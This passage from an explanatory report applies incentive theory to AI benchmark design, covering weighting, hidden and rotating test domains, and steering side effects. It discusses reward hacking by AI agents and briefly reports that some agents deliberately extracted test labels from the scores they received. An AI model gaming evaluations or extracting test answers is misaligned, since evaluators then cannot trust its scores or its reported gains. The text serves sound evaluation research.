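Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when the other task is unmeasurable. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of one more unit of each task, $C_{11}$, $C_{22}$ and $C_{12}$ are the second derivatives of the cost, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement:

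$$\text{bonus}=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

In the example, the numerator is $B_1-\tfrac12B_2$. When creative thinking is worth 20, the best bonus is zero even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. When it is worth 10 and the test has no noise, the best bonus is 5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete.

The sign of $C_{12}$ determines whether the reward should be weaker or stronger than the task's own value suggests. Under the formula, the reward should be stronger if work on one task makes the other easier. Work on one task can also help another in AI training. In the August 2026 study, for example, the fixes also improved a hidden benchmark.

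They also prove that if an unmeasured quality is essential and the worker can move effort freely between tasks, a fixed wage is best. Their example is home remodelling, where contracts seldom reward finishing on time, perhaps because contractors would then put less effort into courtesy and attention to detail.

*SteeringSafety* has a rough counterpart to weaker incentives, one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies. By default it discards any intervention that changes a model's next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a set amount. Without that filter, steering on refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones into separate jobs. Conditional steering does something similar by intervening only on prompts that resemble the target. For refusal, it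 was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias because the target prompts were too similar to ordinary ones.

### The theory applied to AI benchmarks

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this model to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among many dimensions of quality, and evaluators measure only some of them. If $w_i$ is the true value of dimension $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation and $\theta$ the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, the agent acts as if the value were

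$$\theta r_i+(1-\theta)w_i\ \text{ if measured}\qquad\qquad(1-\theta)w_i\ \text{ if unmeasured}$$

They prove that unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they would under an ideal allocation. An unmeasured dimension can still improve over the baseline, because the comparison is only with the ideal. The proof also relies on a fixed budget, which forces dimensions to compete, whereas training a neural network can improve several abilities together.

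Their argument about tools is more useful in practice. An agent with $T$ tools can misuse each one alone or in combination with others. If every pair of tools interacts, there are at least $T+T(T-1)/2$ dimensions to check, or 55 for ten tools and 210 for twenty. Evaluators who write five tests per tool, each covering one dimension, would cover 91% of these dimensions with ten tools and 48% with twenty. Some combinations matter far more than others, though, and one realistic task can test several at once.

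Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out how a benchmark designer should weight test items when AI companies will respond to the weights. For a single item, the best weight is

$$v=\frac{x\,w}{x+rs}$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how cheaply a company can improve it, $s$ is the noise in its score and $r$ is the company's aversion to risk. With $w=1$ and $rs=1$, an item with $x=4$ gets a weight of 0.8 and an equally valuable item with $x=0.25$ gets 0.2.

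Choosing domains by how much developers can improve them directs effort to where it will achieve most, but it is a poor way to choose guard domains, because a domain with little room for improvement may still be easy to damage. For example, Base already answered 90% of harmless requests, so it had little left to gain there, but C lost 80 points.

For several items, the formula becomes $v=(M+r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$, where $M$ describes how effort aimed at one item moves the others and $\Sigma$ describes the noise. An unmeasured domain is equivalent to an item with infinite noise, so its weight is zero, and the weight on any item that draws effort away from it also falls. With the teacher's numbers, the formula gives the same bonuses as Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

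Haupt and colleagues also compared OLMES, a widely used collection of tests, with a survey of 1,500 workers. The test questions very rarely involved the kinds of work that workers most wanted AI to improve. Workers' wishes are only one measure of value, and Haupt and colleagues note that this measure leaves out consumers, students and safety. But by this measure, reweighting the existing questions can help only to a limited extent, because few of them involve the work that workers want improved.

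### Concealing the weights

A designer can also measure every domain and keep the weights secret. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates who can't predict an exam's questions will study the whole syllabus.

In one model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants balanced effort. If the worker knows the pay formula, no menu of simple linear contracts can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and flip a coin after the work is done to decide which one applies. A worker who dislikes risk will then balance the two tasks as insurance against either result.

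In the simplest version, only the task chosen by the coin flip earns anything. If the harder task costs $c$ times as much effort as the easier one, $\beta$ is the rate of pay and $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, the model implies

$$\text{gap in effort}=\frac{\ln c}{r\beta}$$

as long as the worker does some of both. Doubling the aversion to risk halves the gap. As $r$ approaches zero the gap grows until the worker abandons the harder task.

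Ederer and colleagues find that a pay formula the worker knows is better than a hidden one if the worker has no private information, hardly minds risk, or does tasks that the employer has little need to keep in balance. Hiding the formula also costs the employer money, since workers want compensation for the extra risk.

The condition about risk is a serious problem for AI development, because an automated search that keeps the model with the highest expected score takes no account of risk. Suppose one of the five domains in the running example, drawn at random, decides the result. Each model's expected score is then the plain average of its five domain scores, so the search would still choose C over Base. Secret weights would work better on a company that could lose a contract over one bad result, or alongside a gate on whichever domain is drawn.

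### Hidden and rotating domains

Developers keep a hidden domain out of the score that the search optimises and use it to check whether gains extend beyond the tests they targeted, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026. The hidden domain stays informative only while its results do not influence the choice of model.

A hidden domain becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between models, because noise inflates the winner's score there, as it does in the main score. On a 250-prompt test, if ten models all had a true score of 90, the highest scorer would be about 3 points too high on average. With 100 such models, it would be about 5 points too high, enough to hide a moderate loss.

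Detailed feedback makes a domain's test unreliable sooner. A score on 250 prompts can take 251 values, so each score reveals up to 8 bits of information about the test, while a pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

Years of reuse by human researchers do not always make a benchmark's rankings unreliable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) evaluated existing models on a new test set for the ImageNet image benchmark, after years of competition on the old one. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept nearly the same order, so the drop probably came from harder images rather than overfitting to the old test set. This result may not apply to automated searches, because they can make far more submissions than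 a human team and some agents have deliberately extracted test labels from the scores they received.

Rotating the hidden domains spreads the wear from repeated testing over a larger pool. Suppose evaluators keep 20 hidden domains and test five at random for each release. If a change has damaged one of the 20, the chance that they test it is 25% in the first release, 68% within four releases and 90% within eight. Users live with the damage in the meantime. As with a gate, evaluators also need to compare every release with the same fixed baseline.

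### Choosing what to guard

Open-ended audits can find problems that nobody thought to list. An auditor, human or AI, talks to the model in many invented situations and reports anything odd. But if the auditor fills in a fixed set of ratings, as in the Petri audits described earlier, the results cover only what those ratings measure. Open-ended audits are hard to compare, since two auditors may explore different situations. They are best for suggesting new domains, which evaluators can then test on both the old model and the new one with the same prompts.

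Known side effects are a better guide than convenience for choosing the regular guard domains. Knowledge and reasoning tests are familiar and easy to run, but their scores barely changed in the steering studies. Based on the studies in this section, better candidates are refusals of harmful requests (measured on more than one benchmark), sycophancy and other social behaviours, moral judgement and political views. Refusals of harmless requests and instruction following are also good candidates, because methods in the August 2026 study often made both worse.

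A list of domains chosen for one model may not suit another. When Siu and colleagues removed refusals, moral judgement got much worse on Llama but barely declined on Qwen. Within the Qwen family, though, social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering at all three sizes tested. A developer could therefore run a broad set of tests on a small model first and then, when working on a larger model from the same family, guard against losses in the domains whose scores changed.

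### What a score can support

A score with good coverage can still fail to justify the claim someone draws from it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, the paper that distinguished a common scale from acceptable trade-offs, also discusses *projectibility*, which is whether a result supports a particular claim about untested cases.

Model B lost nothing in any of the five domains, so a developer can prefer it to Base without knowing whether a point of honesty is worth as much as a point of instruction following, or which losses would be acceptable. This does not show that B is a safer assistant in general, because that claim also covers bias, political views and many situations unlike the test prompts.

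The paper gives an invented example from legal research. Lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an AI tool's drafts, but the tool also leaves out a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure does not include a search for missing cases. One memo in five is therefore seriously defective, although the 99% figure is correct.

Even a test of the right subject can rank models in the wrong order. The paper cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people and then observed the models' behaviour in corresponding tasks. Models that appeared more sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to behave in less sexist or racist ways in the tasks.

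Its remedy is to state each claim narrowly, set the standard before testing, and label the outcome *supported*, *defeated* or *unresolved*. In another invented case, a law firm accepts a tool for a given kind of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos are defective. For one kind, lawyers find one defective memo in 200, which puts the upper limit on the defect rate at 2.35%, so the claim is supported. For another kind, they find 18 in 200, so the claim is defeated, regardless of the good results on the first kind. The claim for the next version of the tool is unresolved because nobody has tested it.
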